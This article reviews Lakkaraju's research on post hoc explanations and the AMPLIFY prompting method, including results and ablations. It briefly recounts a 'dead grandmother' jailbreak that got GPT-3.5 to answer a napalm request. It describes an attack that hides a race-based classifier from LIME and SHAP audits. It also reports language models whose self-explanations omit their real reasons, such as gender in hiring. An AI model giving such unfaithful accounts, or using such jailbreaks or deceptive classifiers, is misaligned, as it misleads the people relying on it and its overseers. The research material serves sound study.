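# Himabindu Lakkaraju on using post hoc explanations to improve language models, and language models to explain other models

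## What are post hoc explanations, and what has Lakkaraju said about their reliability?

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction, produced after training and without changing the model. People want these explanations because the most accurate models are often the hardest to understand. Some are black-box models, whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not the internals. Others can be inspected but are too complicated for anyone to see why they made a prediction. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, a post hoc explanation should show the bank, the applicant or a regulator whether income, debt or a less defensible factor decided the outcome.

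Himabindu Lakkaraju is an assistant professor at Harvard, with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. Her homepage describes her field as trustworthy and regulatable AI, and several of her group's best-known papers found fault with post hoc explanations. In 2023 the group and its collaborators put such explanations to new uses. In *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023) proposed AMPLIFY, a method that picks out the words that mattered most to a small language model and adds them to the prompt of a much larger one to raise the larger model's accuracy. The method depends on the explanations carrying useful information. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) asked a large language model to identify which inputs drove another model's prediction, which depends on the language model being able to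 produce accurate explanations. Their paper, *In-Context Explainers*, was first titled *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*

### How a prediction becomes a list of scores

Both papers focus mainly on feature attributions, which score each piece of the input, or feature, for its influence on a prediction. A feature might be a word in a sentence or a column in a table. The AMPLIFY paper gives the example of a film review: "RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals." If a model labels the review positive, a feature attribution might give high scores to "great" and "amazing" and scores near zero to "movie", "has" and "and". AMPLIFY would select the highest-scoring words and tell the larger model that "great" and "amazing" are important cues to the sentiment.

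Gradient methods obtain the scores by calculus, which requires access to the model's internals. A language model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into an embedding, a list of numbers. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $f_y(x)$ for the score that the model gives to label $y$ on input $x$. The method known as vanilla gradient measures how sharply that score responds to a tiny change in the token's embedding:

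$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

Gradient × Input multiplies the same gradient by the embedding itself:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

Vanilla gradient and Gradient × Input can rank features differently even on a trivial model. For example, a model might compute $2a + 0.1b$ from a table with two columns, $a$ and $b$. For a row with $a = 1$ and $b = 100$, vanilla gradient gives the columns scores of 2 and 0.1, so $a$ ranks first. Gradient × Input gives them 2 and 10, so $b$ ranks first. Both rankings are valid because vanilla gradient measures sensitivity, while Gradient × Input measures, in this simple case, how much each column adds to the total.

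Companies that sell access to large language models often withhold the gradients, and calculating them for a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power. AMPLIFY therefore generates explanations from a small open proxy model, such as GPT-2, and uses them in place of the large model's.

Perturbation methods need only inputs and outputs. A perturbation is a small change to an input, made to see how the prediction responds. LIME, one of the two most popular methods of this kind, would take the film review, delete words at random to make many damaged copies, and record the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the linear model's weights as the explanation. The underlying model may be wildly non-linear overall; LIME assumes only that a straight line describes it tolerably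 well near this one input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the objective as

$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \sum_{x' \in X'} \left[f(x') - g(x')\right]^2 \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model being explained, $g$ is a candidate linear model, and $X'$ is the set of altered inputs. The term $\pi_x(x')$ weights each altered input by how close it is to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, which in LIME is the number of non-zero weights in $g$.

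SHAP, the other popular method, fits the same formula but takes its closeness weights from game theory, so each feature's score is its average contribution relative to a baseline. Suppose a model gives the review a 0.5 probability of being positive with both "great" and "amazing" hidden, 0.8 with only "great" showing, 0.7 with only "amazing" showing, and 0.9 with both. Revealing "great" adds 0.3 if it is revealed first and 0.2 if it is revealed second, so its score is the average, 0.25. "Amazing" likewise scores 0.15. The scores sum to 0.4, which is the difference between the model's prediction (0.9) and the baseline (0.5). SHAP scores always sum to this difference, however many features there are.

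### Examples, rationales and prompts

Both 2023 proposals rely on in-context learning, in which a large language model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In answer-only prompting, each example gives only an input and its answer. For instance, a prompt might contain several reviews with their labels, followed by a new review for the model to label. A rationale is text added to an example to explain why its answer is right. In chain-of-thought prompting, the rationales are reasoning steps written by people, and the model writes its own steps before answering.

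Someone has to write those steps for every new task. AMPLIFY is meant to save that labour by generating the rationales automatically from feature attributions. But a feature attribution shows what moved a model towards a label, whereas a rationale is supposed to explain why the label is correct. The words that push GPT-2 towards "positive" may be good reasons for calling a review positive, as "great" and "amazing" are, or they may be accidents of GPT-2's training.

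### Faithful or merely convincing

Researchers judge explanations by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility, and an explanation often meets one but not the other. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. A physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit. The explanation misled the physician because it was plausible but unfaithful.

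Researchers can test plausibility fairly easily by showing people explanations and asking them. They can't test faithfulness directly, because nobody has an independent record of a large model's reasons to check an explanation against. Instead, they use indirect measures, such as changing the features that an explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because these measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

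### The group's record of doubt

Slack and colleagues, with Lakkaraju as senior author, attacked LIME and SHAP at the point where both depend on perturbation. Randomly altered inputs tend not to look like real data, so a dishonest vendor can train a detector to tell the two apart and then build a classifier with two faces:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

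The attack applies the biased classifier $f$ to real people and the harmless classifier $\psi$ to the altered records that LIME and SHAP mostly query. The researchers tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, with an $f$ that used only race and a $\psi$ that used only a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first, instead of race, for all of the held-out defendants. With SHAP, the attack displaced race from first place in 84% of cases. This fell to 67% when $\psi$ used two made-up features, because SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total and so tend to spread across several features.

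The attack requires someone who wants to deceive, so it is not evidence that LIME and SHAP go wrong on an honestly built model. Slack and colleagues also did not test gradient methods, the kind that AMPLIFY uses. Their result is more relevant to the work of Kroeger and colleagues, because some of the prompts in that work show a language model perturbed inputs and the outputs that the model being explained gives for them. A classifier built for this attack would presumably mislead the language model as it misleads LIME, provided its detector could still recognise the perturbed inputs.

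Honest models bring trouble of their own. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them (84%) said they had often met explanations of the same prediction that disagreed. Most cared less about exact scores than about which features came out on top, so the researchers defined feature agreement as the share of top features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

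$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if both explanations put it in the same position. On a classifier of news text, with the top 11 words compared, rank agreement fell below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is harsh because one extra word near the top of a list shifts every word below it. On the more forgiving measure, feature agreement, vanilla gradient and Gradient × Input reached 0.61, so about four of their top 11 words still differed. On images divided into regions, however, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top features.

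As the two-column example showed, methods can disagree because they measure different things, so a low score does not establish that either explanation is false. But it is hard to choose between them in practice. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The same choice arises with AMPLIFY, because it passes on only a handful of top words and a different method may select different ones.

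In an appendix on limitations in the AMPLIFY paper, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues write that the method may inherit known problems of post hoc explanations, and they name robustness, stability and the disagreement problem. Krishna is the first author of both this paper and the study of disagreement.

Lakkaraju also doubts the explanations that language models give of their own answers. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal and colleagues argue that these self-explanations are plausible by default, because developers train the models on human writing and then reward replies that human raters like. That process doesn't reward an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. The paper is a position paper, and it gives examples rather than experimental figures. In one, GPT-3.5 refused a request for instructions to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important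 words in the prompt. When the user put the same request in a story about a dead grandmother, the model complied, although the word "napalm" was still there. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the refusal had not really rested on that word. This inference is a little quick, because the word may have pushed the model towards refusal both times and been outweighed by the story the second time.

They still see some use for self-explanations. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants the textbook multiplication, whatever the model did internally, but a doctor, lawyer or lender needs to know what the model relied on. Lakkaraju and her co-authors argue that faithfulness is essential for such high-stakes uses and that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure or guarantee it. They suggest three ways to improve it: fine-tuning on high-quality explanations, including examples of faithful explanations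 in prompts, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal components. Lakkaraju has continued to work on mechanistic interpretability, and ML Anthology's page on her lists a 2026 paper on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

Recent evidence on the reliability of self-explanations, in which a model explains its own answers, is mixed. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, yet its explanations never mentioned gender. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models by having other models predict how each would answer a slightly different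 question. Seeing the self-explanation closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy and a perfect score, though 5–15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. These findings are compatible because explanations can be informative overall and still omit an important factor, such as gender in a hiring decision.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations written by other models, even when those models were stronger. They take this to suggest that a model has some information about itself that an outside explainer lacks. The models that Kroeger and colleagues tried to explain are small classifiers that produce no text, so any explanation of them has to come from an outside explainer.

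## How does AMPLIFY turn a small model's explanations into a better prompt?

Krishna and colleagues posted the AMPLIFY paper in May 2023 and later presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted to replace the human-written steps of chain-of-thought prompting, which are costly and, they noted, sometimes lower a model's score. Because they could not obtain the gradients of a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, AMPLIFY takes its attributions from a proxy model more than a thousand times smaller.

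### The four steps

As an invented example, suppose the task is to label short film reviews as positive or negative, and the large model is GPT-3.5.

The user first chooses a proxy. Krishna and colleagues tried GPT-2 (about 125 million parameters) and Google's BERT (about 110 million). The user can use the proxy as is or fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the task. The paper's main results come from a fine-tuned GPT-2, so the user in the invented example fine-tunes GPT-2 on labelled reviews.

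The second step selects examples for the prompt. The large model answers a set of validation questions, whose answers the user already knows, and AMPLIFY keeps only the ones it gets wrong. It ranks these by the Misclassification Confidence Score (MCS), which is the proxy's probability for the wrong label minus its probability for the true label:

$$\text{MCS}(x) = p_{\text{proxy}}(\text{wrong label} \mid x) - p_{\text{proxy}}(\text{true label} \mid x)$$

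The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 1 means that the proxy is confidently wrong as well. Krishna and colleagues reason that the worst mistakes make the most instructive corrections, so the highest-scoring questions go into the prompt. In the invented example, GPT-3.5 calls three positive reviews negative:

| Invented review (true label: positive) | Proxy: negative | Proxy: positive | MCS |
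|---|---|---|---|
| I expected a disaster and got an unforgettable evening | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Not half as dull as the poster | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Bleak, slow and quietly wonderful | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

If the prompt has room for two examples, AMPLIFY takes the first two reviews. The researchers themselves tried prompts with five and with ten.

In the third step, AMPLIFY computes feature attributions on the proxy, by default with Gradient × Input. It computes them for the true label, even when the proxy predicted a different one. For the first review, they show which words counted most towards "positive", although GPT-2 gave that label a probability of only 0.15. In such cases the attributions do not strictly explain the proxy's prediction, because they are for a label it did not predict.

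Each token has its own score, so AMPLIFY averages the scores of the tokens in each word and keeps the five highest-scoring words. Suppose GPT-2 splits "unforgettable" into "un", "forget" and "table", with scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.60. The word then scores 0.40. The rest of the top five might be "evening" (0.25), "got" (0.20), "expected" (0.12) and "an" (0.05), with "disaster" at −0.50 and the remaining words close to zero. AMPLIFY keeps five words even when a nine-word review doesn't contain five good clues, so here it includes "an", which is filler.

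The fourth step puts the words into a fixed sentence, which serves as the rationale:

> The key words: unforgettable, evening, got, expected and an are important clues to predict positive as the correct answer.

The prompt gives the first review, this sentence and the label "positive", then does the same for the second review, and ends with the new review that GPT-3.5 has to label.

AMPLIFY cannot supply key words for the new review, because the third step needs the true label, which is what the user wants to find out. Any benefit must come from what the large model picks up from the worked examples. In the sample outputs that Krishna and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 imitates the pattern of those examples, first naming its own clues in the new question and then answering. In this respect, AMPLIFY closely resembles chain-of-thought prompting, with a list of clues in place of the reasoning steps.

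One of their samples concerns a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery occasionally, but the red wire is never supposed to. One day both touch it, and the model must decide whether a typical person would say that the red wire caused the short circuit. GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly with answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts. It answered correctly with AMPLIFY, and its clues included "red wire" and "never supposed". The prompt's examples listed only single words, so the model did more than copy their format when it gave phrases. The researchers chose this sample to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the clues make the difference.

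People don't have to write rationales for AMPLIFY, but it needs more labelled data than competing methods. Answer-only prompting needs a handful of questions with answers, while AMPLIFY needs enough validation questions for the large model to get several wrong. The version used for the main results also needs a training set for GPT-2.

### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Krishna and colleagues compared AMPLIFY with answer-only and chain-of-thought prompting on two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and its chat-oriented successor GPT-3.5. They used seven tasks. Five came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that language models of the time found difficult:

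- Snarks: pick the sarcastic sentence.
- Causal Judgment: say how a typical person would answer a question about causes, as with the red wire.
- Ruin Names: find the funniest alteration of an artist's or film's name.
- Formal Fallacies: tell valid arguments from invalid ones.
- Salient Translation Error Detection: decide which of six kinds of error a translation contains.

The other two were CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and Coin Flip, an artificial puzzle about whether a coin ends up heads. The scores below are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

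| | Answer-only | Chain-of-thought | AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, average of seven tasks | 56.8 | 58.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-3.5, average of seven tasks | 60.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5, Snarks | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Causal Judgment | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 |

The chain-of-thought average of 58.0 reported for GPT-3 looks like a mistake, because the seven scores behind it average 59.4. Using 59.4 reduces AMPLIFY's lead over chain-of-thought on GPT-3 from 9.2 points to 7.8.

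AMPLIFY scored highest in all 14 combinations of model and task. Chain-of-thought prompting scored below answer-only prompting in five of them, including Snarks with GPT-3.5. This fits the complaint that human-written reasoning steps are unreliable on tasks of this kind.

The abstract reports an improvement of "about 10-25%". These are presumably percentage points, since the paper describes the 16.6-point gain on Snarks with GPT-3.5 as 16%. The gains over answer-only prompting range from 2.2 points (CommonsenseQA on GPT-3.5) to 27.8 points (Snarks on GPT-3). Six of the 14 gains fall between 10 and 25 points, seven are smaller and one is larger. The average gains, 10.4 points on GPT-3 and 11.9 on GPT-3.5, are near the bottom of the abstract's range. "About 10 points on average, with wide variation" would have been a fairer summary.

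Some of the improved scores were still poor. On Formal Fallacies, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3.5's score from 51.4% to 59.9%, while the average human rater got 90.8%.

### Where key words are not enough

In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues report a test on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Answer-only prompting solved 22.7% of them, AMPLIFY solved 27.4%, and chain-of-thought prompting, which uses human-written steps, solved 43.5%. AMPLIFY's improvement over answer-only prompting was less than a quarter of chain-of-thought's.

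A made-up problem shows why. Ana buys four pencils at 30 cents each and pays with two dollars. How much change does she get? A list of key words might contain "four", "30", "two" and "change", but it would not show the model that it has to multiply first and then subtract. The researchers say that solving such problems takes several steps of reasoning, which post hoc explanations are not designed to capture. They do not offer AMPLIFY as a replacement for chain-of-thought, and recommend it for tasks that depend on understanding language, where good human-written steps are hard to obtain.

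Results on three more BIG-Bench Hard tasks broadly support this division. AMPLIFY beat chain-of-thought by 4.0 points on working out what a pronoun refers to and by 2.3 points on judging the order of adjectives. Its lead was only 0.5 points on sorting words alphabetically, which depends on spelling rather than meaning.

### How many questions the scores rest on

Krishna and colleagues do not give the sizes of their test sets, but judging by the scores, the Snarks set probably had 36 questions and the Causal Judgment set 38. All six main Snarks scores are multiples of 1/36, cut off after one decimal place. For example, 33/36 is 91.66...%, which the paper prints as 91.6. The Causal Judgment scores are multiples of 1/38, cut off in the same way.

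The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, supports the inference. It divides each task in BIG-bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard was drawn, into a training part and a validation part. The validation parts have exactly 36 questions for Snarks and 38 for Causal Judgment. They have 89 for Ruin Names and 199 for Salient Translation Error Detection, which also fit the paper's scores on those two tasks.

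On this reading, the jump on Snarks from 75.0% to 91.6% means that GPT-3.5 got 33 questions right instead of 27. The standard error of a score of 27 out of 36 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{36}} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 percentage points, and for 33 out of 36 it is about 5 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the difference between them would have a standard error of nearly 9 points, so a gap of 16.7 points is about twice its standard error. That is borderline.

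Both prompts were in fact tested on the same questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed. If AMPLIFY corrected six answers and made no right answers wrong, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time, assuming each change was equally likely to help or hurt. If it corrected nine and made three wrong, the figure is about 15%. The published scores are compatible with either.

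AMPLIFY's gain of 5.3 points on Causal Judgment with GPT-3 needs similar caution, because that test set is also small and the gain amounts to two questions out of 38. The result on translation errors with GPT-3.5 is much firmer, at 121 correct answers out of 199 against 86, a gap of more than three standard errors. Noise alone is also unlikely to have put AMPLIFY ahead in all 14 comparisons, even allowing for both models having answered the same questions. The small test sets make the size of the gain on a particular task very uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that there was a gain.

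AMPLIFY draws its prompt examples from a validation set, but its test sets appear to be what BIG-bench calls validation sets, and the paper does not say whether the two overlap. Presumably the researchers set aside some of the training questions (145 for Snarks) to choose their examples from. If they did not, some test questions could have appeared in the prompts with their answers.

### The benchmark since 2023

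GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now outdated, and so are these scores. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, report that leading models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers had stopped including it in their evaluation reports. They also found that eight of the 23 old tasks had only two possible answers, which made guessing more likely to succeed, and that some tasks had shortcuts. In a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, for instance, three commands of one type always meant a triangle.

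Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task with a harder one, including the five that AMPLIFY had used. Judging the sarcasm of three Reddit exchanges at once replaces Snarks, and picking the funniest caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon replaces Ruin Names. Logic puzzles with distracting clues replace Formal Fallacies, and a harder set of questions about causes replaces Causal Judgment. Instead of spotting translation errors, a model works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples.

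In early 2025, the best general-purpose model averaged 23.9% on the new benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 54.2%, the best score among reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It was far ahead of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, on counting, planning and arithmetic. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on sarcasm (24.0% against 38.5%) and cartoon captions (16.0% against 23.0%), and the two tied at 54.0% on questions about causes. Long reasoning therefore helped least on the kinds of task where AMPLIFY had done well, though other differences between o3-mini and GPT-4o could also have contributed.

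Scores on the harder benchmark have since risen quickly. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, an open model less than a fifth the size of GPT-3, lists a score of 74.4%, compared with 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B from the previous generation. These appear to be plain averages, like the 54.2% for o3-mini. Kazemi and colleagues prefer the stricter harmonic mean, on which Gemma 3 27B scored only 4.9%.

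Other tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. *HyperLogic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese, compares three frontier models on seven existing tests of reasoning in natural language and finds them within three points of one another on five. A model that already answers more than 90% of the questions in BIG-Bench Hard correctly cannot gain the 10 to 12 points that AMPLIFY added on average in 2023.

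## Do AMPLIFY's gains come from the explanations?

An AMPLIFY prompt differs from an answer-only prompt in several ways. Its examples are questions that the large model got wrong, it may include more examples, and it leads the model to list clues before answering. Only the choice of clue words in the examples depends on the explanations, so the explanations could account for most of the average gain of 10 to 12 points or very little of it.

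Krishna and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that change one component of a method at a time. These narrow down the possible sources of AMPLIFY's gains, but the paper lacks two controls that would have helped more. One is an answer-only prompt built from the same hard examples, and the other is an AMPLIFY prompt with randomly chosen key words.

### The choice of examples

In one ablation, the researchers kept the key words but chose the examples at random instead of by highest Misclassification Confidence Score (MCS). The average score was 59.3% on GPT-3 and 62.0% on GPT-3.5, only 2.5 and 1.2 points above answer-only prompting. Across the 14 combinations of model and task, these prompts scored higher than answer-only prompting in seven, lower in six and the same in one. Choosing the examples with the highest MCS raised the average by 7.9 points on GPT-3 and 10.7 on GPT-3.5.

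The examples may account for nearly all of AMPLIFY's gains, but the hard examples also came with key words, and a hard example may help only when a rationale shows what the model missed. An answer-only prompt with the same hard examples would have tested whether they help on their own.

The meaning of "random" is also unclear. The paper's text implies that the researchers drew at random from the questions the large model had got wrong, while the table's caption says only "randomly chosen samples". The results fit the caption better. The researchers also tried the examples with the lowest MCS, questions that the large model got wrong but GPT-2 was most inclined to get right. These averaged 65.4% and 69.8%, not far below the 67.2% and 72.7% for the highest MCS. A random draw from the same pool would mix low and high scores, so it should do about as well, but it did worse than both in all 14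 comparisons.

The simplest explanation is that the random examples came from the whole validation set, including many questions that the large model could already answer. If so, choosing examples from the large model's mistakes adds 6.1 points on GPT-3 and 7.8 on GPT-3.5, and ranking those mistakes with GPT-2 adds only another 1.8 and 2.9. Alternatively, questions at both extremes may make better examples than those in the middle, but nothing else in the paper supports this.

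The number of examples matters too. Going from five to ten raised AMPLIFY's average by 2.2 points on GPT-3 and 3.2 on GPT-3.5. Krishna and colleagues followed earlier papers in building their answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts, and they do not report how many examples those prompts contained. If these baselines had fewer than ten, some of AMPLIFY's lead comes from the extra examples.

AMPLIFY's main scores also appear to use whichever number of key words worked best for each task. With GPT-3.5, the 91.6% on Snarks matches the result for five key words, while the 77.9% on CommonsenseQA matches the result for seven. This inflates the scores only slightly, because either setting alone averages more than 72%.

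### The choice of words

Most of the ablations change the examples as well as the words. Fine-tuning GPT-2, for instance, alters its attributions, but it also alters the probabilities behind the MCS and therefore which questions go into the prompt. Two comparisons should leave the examples alone:

| Change to AMPLIFY | Gain on GPT-3 | Gain on GPT-3.5 | Same examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples → highest MCS | 7.9 | 10.7 | No |
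| Five examples → ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | No |
| Untuned GPT-2 → fine-tuned GPT-2 | 5.0 | 7.3 | No |
| Two key words → five | 4.1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Vanilla gradient → Gradient × Input | 2.1 | 3.9 | Yes |

Gradient × Input beat vanilla gradient in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task and tied in the other two. The gap was 12.4 points on Ruin Names with GPT-3.5, but on average, as Krishna and colleagues observe, switching between gradient methods makes no drastic difference. Gradient × Input may do better because vanilla gradient measures only how strongly a word affects the score, not in which direction, so it can select words that count against the right answer. The two methods also tend to agree on many of their top words, so switching between them probably replaces only some of the key words in a prompt.

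Using five key words instead of two helped in all 14 combinations, though a longer list also shows the large model how to write a longer list of its own. Together, these comparisons suggest that the choice of words adds at least a few points, but we can't tell from them how much better the attributed words are than random ones.

The strongest reason to doubt that the gains come from the explanations is that GPT-2 does so poorly on the tasks. On Snarks, a test of sarcasm detection where guessing would give 50%, it scores 38.8% without fine-tuning and 47.2% with it. Yet GPT-3.5 scores 88.8% when the untuned GPT-2 supplies the key words and ranks the examples. It would be odd for a model with no apparent ability to spot sarcasm to be good at finding the words that signal it.

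Krishna and colleagues reply that GPT-2 understands language well enough to provide useful explanations, even if it can't do the task. They add that most of the tasks where the untuned model did nearly as well have little training data, so fine-tuning could not teach it much. And because the attributions are for the true label, GPT-2 doesn't have to find the answer. Their results with GPT-2-medium, a larger proxy, offer some support. Without fine-tuning, it brought GPT-3.5's average to 69.3%, compared with 65.5% for the smaller GPT-2. But changing the proxy again changes the examples too.

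AMPLIFY's gains may instead come mostly from using hard examples and listing clues, with almost any sensible words working as clues. The Snarks results fit this idea well. The results on Ruin Names, Formal Fallacies and CommonsenseQA fit it less well, because GPT-3.5 did worse on them with an untuned proxy than with answer-only prompting. If hard examples and a list of clues were enough, the untuned proxy should have helped on these tasks too, unless its poor ranking of the examples caused the drop.

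### Small models that explain themselves

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, supplied versions of both missing controls, though on much smaller models than GPT-3. Their method removes the proxy. A small language model answers a set of questions, and the user picks examples either from those it got right or from those it got wrong. The same model then provides the rationales, in one of three ways:

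- An attribution method scores the words of the question for the correct answer, as in AMPLIFY. The researchers used KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and DeepLift, which traces a prediction back through the network and compares it with a baseline input.
- The model is told the correct answer and names the most important words itself.
- The model is told the correct answer and writes a three-step explanation of it.

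Bhan and colleagues tested the method on Snarks, Causal Judgment, CommonsenseQA and two other multiple-choice sets, ARC Challenge and Social IQa. They gave the same examples to every method, including answer-only prompting and a version of AMPLIFY that took its key words from a fine-tuned BERT. This isolates the effect of the rationales but leaves out AMPLIFY's own way of choosing examples.

The published scores average 52.4% for answer-only prompting and 56.6% for AMPLIFY's key words across three models with 7 billion parameters, all five tasks and both ways of choosing examples. With the examples held fixed, AMPLIFY's key words therefore added about 4 points. Self-AMPLIFY averages 58.6% with DeepLift key words and 61.9% with three-step explanations.

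That gain is less impressive than it looks. On Snarks and Causal Judgment, which have two possible answers, answer-only prompting averaged 41.0% and AMPLIFY 47.7%. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing, so AMPLIFY may only have reduced a bias towards the wrong option. On the other three tasks, its gain was 2.5 points. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, AMPLIFY did no better than answer-only prompting.

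The scores are also noisy because they come from single runs. Self-AMPLIFY with DeepLift averages about 61% on Mistral-7B in this comparison but only 57.7% in a separate experiment with ten runs, some of them on smaller test sets.

The ten-run experiment is more reliable, and it includes key words chosen at random. Random key words averaged 54.6% on Mistral-7B, about 3 points below DeepLift. DeepLift did better in nine of the ten combinations of task and way of choosing examples, and tied in the other. The difference is well beyond the variation between runs, so the choice of words matters, at least for this model. But the difference is much smaller than the gains Krishna and colleagues reported for AMPLIFY as a whole.

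The results also count against part of the rival reading. If the gains came mostly from hard examples, answer-only prompts should score higher when they use questions the model got wrong. On the three larger models, they averaged 51.6% with those questions and 53.2% with questions the model got right. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may benefit more from questions they got wrong than these small models do, but nobody has published the same comparison for them.

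### Written explanations instead of key words

A more recent study, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), used larger test sets and newer models. It tested rationales written in ordinary sentences on six benchmarks and four models: GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The six examples in each prompt were questions the model had got wrong. The rationales came from the tested model, from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, or, on two benchmarks, from people.

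On Snarks, the average score rose from 58.7% without rationales to 81.4% with rationales from o3-mini. On Causal Judgment, it rose only from 61.9% to 65.4%. Asking the models to think step by step, with no examples, gave 75.2% on Snarks and 64.8% on Causal Judgment. Much of the improvement may therefore come from getting a model to write out reasons before it answers.

Dhaini and colleagues also tested this directly by keeping the examples fixed but giving each one a rationale from another question in the same benchmark. The table shows the results for five benchmarks, using whichever source of rationales did best on each. The last column is the score with correct rationales minus the reported drop.

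| Benchmark (source of rationales) | No rationales | Correct rationales | Swapped rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks (o3-mini) | 61.4 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Boolean Expressions (GPT-4o-mini) | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Causal Judgment (o3-mini) | 62.6 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| ECQA, commonsense questions (people) | 80.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (people) | 73.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

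On Boolean Expressions, where a model works out whether a logical expression is true, swapping the rationales removed nearly all of the gain. The models evidently needed to see how each example led to its answer. On Snarks, about 70% of the gain remained, and the score with swapped rationales was almost the same as with step-by-step thinking alone. Most of the gain on Snarks seems to come from the format, with perhaps 6 points from having the right rationale beside each example.

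The study by Dhaini and colleagues is only indirect evidence about AMPLIFY, even though it included Snarks, the task on which AMPLIFY gained most. Chain-of-thought prompting had lowered GPT-3.5's score on Snarks, so writing out reasons did not help that model in the same way. More importantly, Dhaini and colleagues did not test key words from feature attributions, and a sentence explaining why a remark is sarcastic contains far more information than a list of five words.

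### Does a useful rationale have to be faithful?

A faithful attribution would show which words moved GPT-2 towards a label, but the words behind GPT-2's guesses might not help GPT-3.5 answer correctly. A rise in GPT-3.5's accuracy also does not show that the attributions describe GPT-2 correctly.

Krishna and colleagues tested the connection by choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations, measuring faithfulness by how much GPT-2's output changed when they altered the top words. This gave averages of 64.3% on GPT-3 and 69.7% on GPT-3.5, about 3 points below choosing by highest MCS. The researchers conclude that faithful explanations may not be enough for the best performance. Choosing by faithfulness still beat choosing at random, by 5.0 points on GPT-3 and 7.7 on GPT-3.5. This is evidence that faithfulness helps if the random examples also came from the large model's mistakes,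 but if they came from the whole validation set, the advantage may come only from using harder questions.

In the ten-run experiment by Bhan and colleagues, the words that Mistral-7B itself named did as well as those from two attribution methods, with all three averaging between 57.5% and 57.7%. Nobody checked whether the words Mistral-7B named had influenced its answers. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of any of their rationales, and they warn readers to interpret them with caution because the rationales were meant only to raise accuracy.

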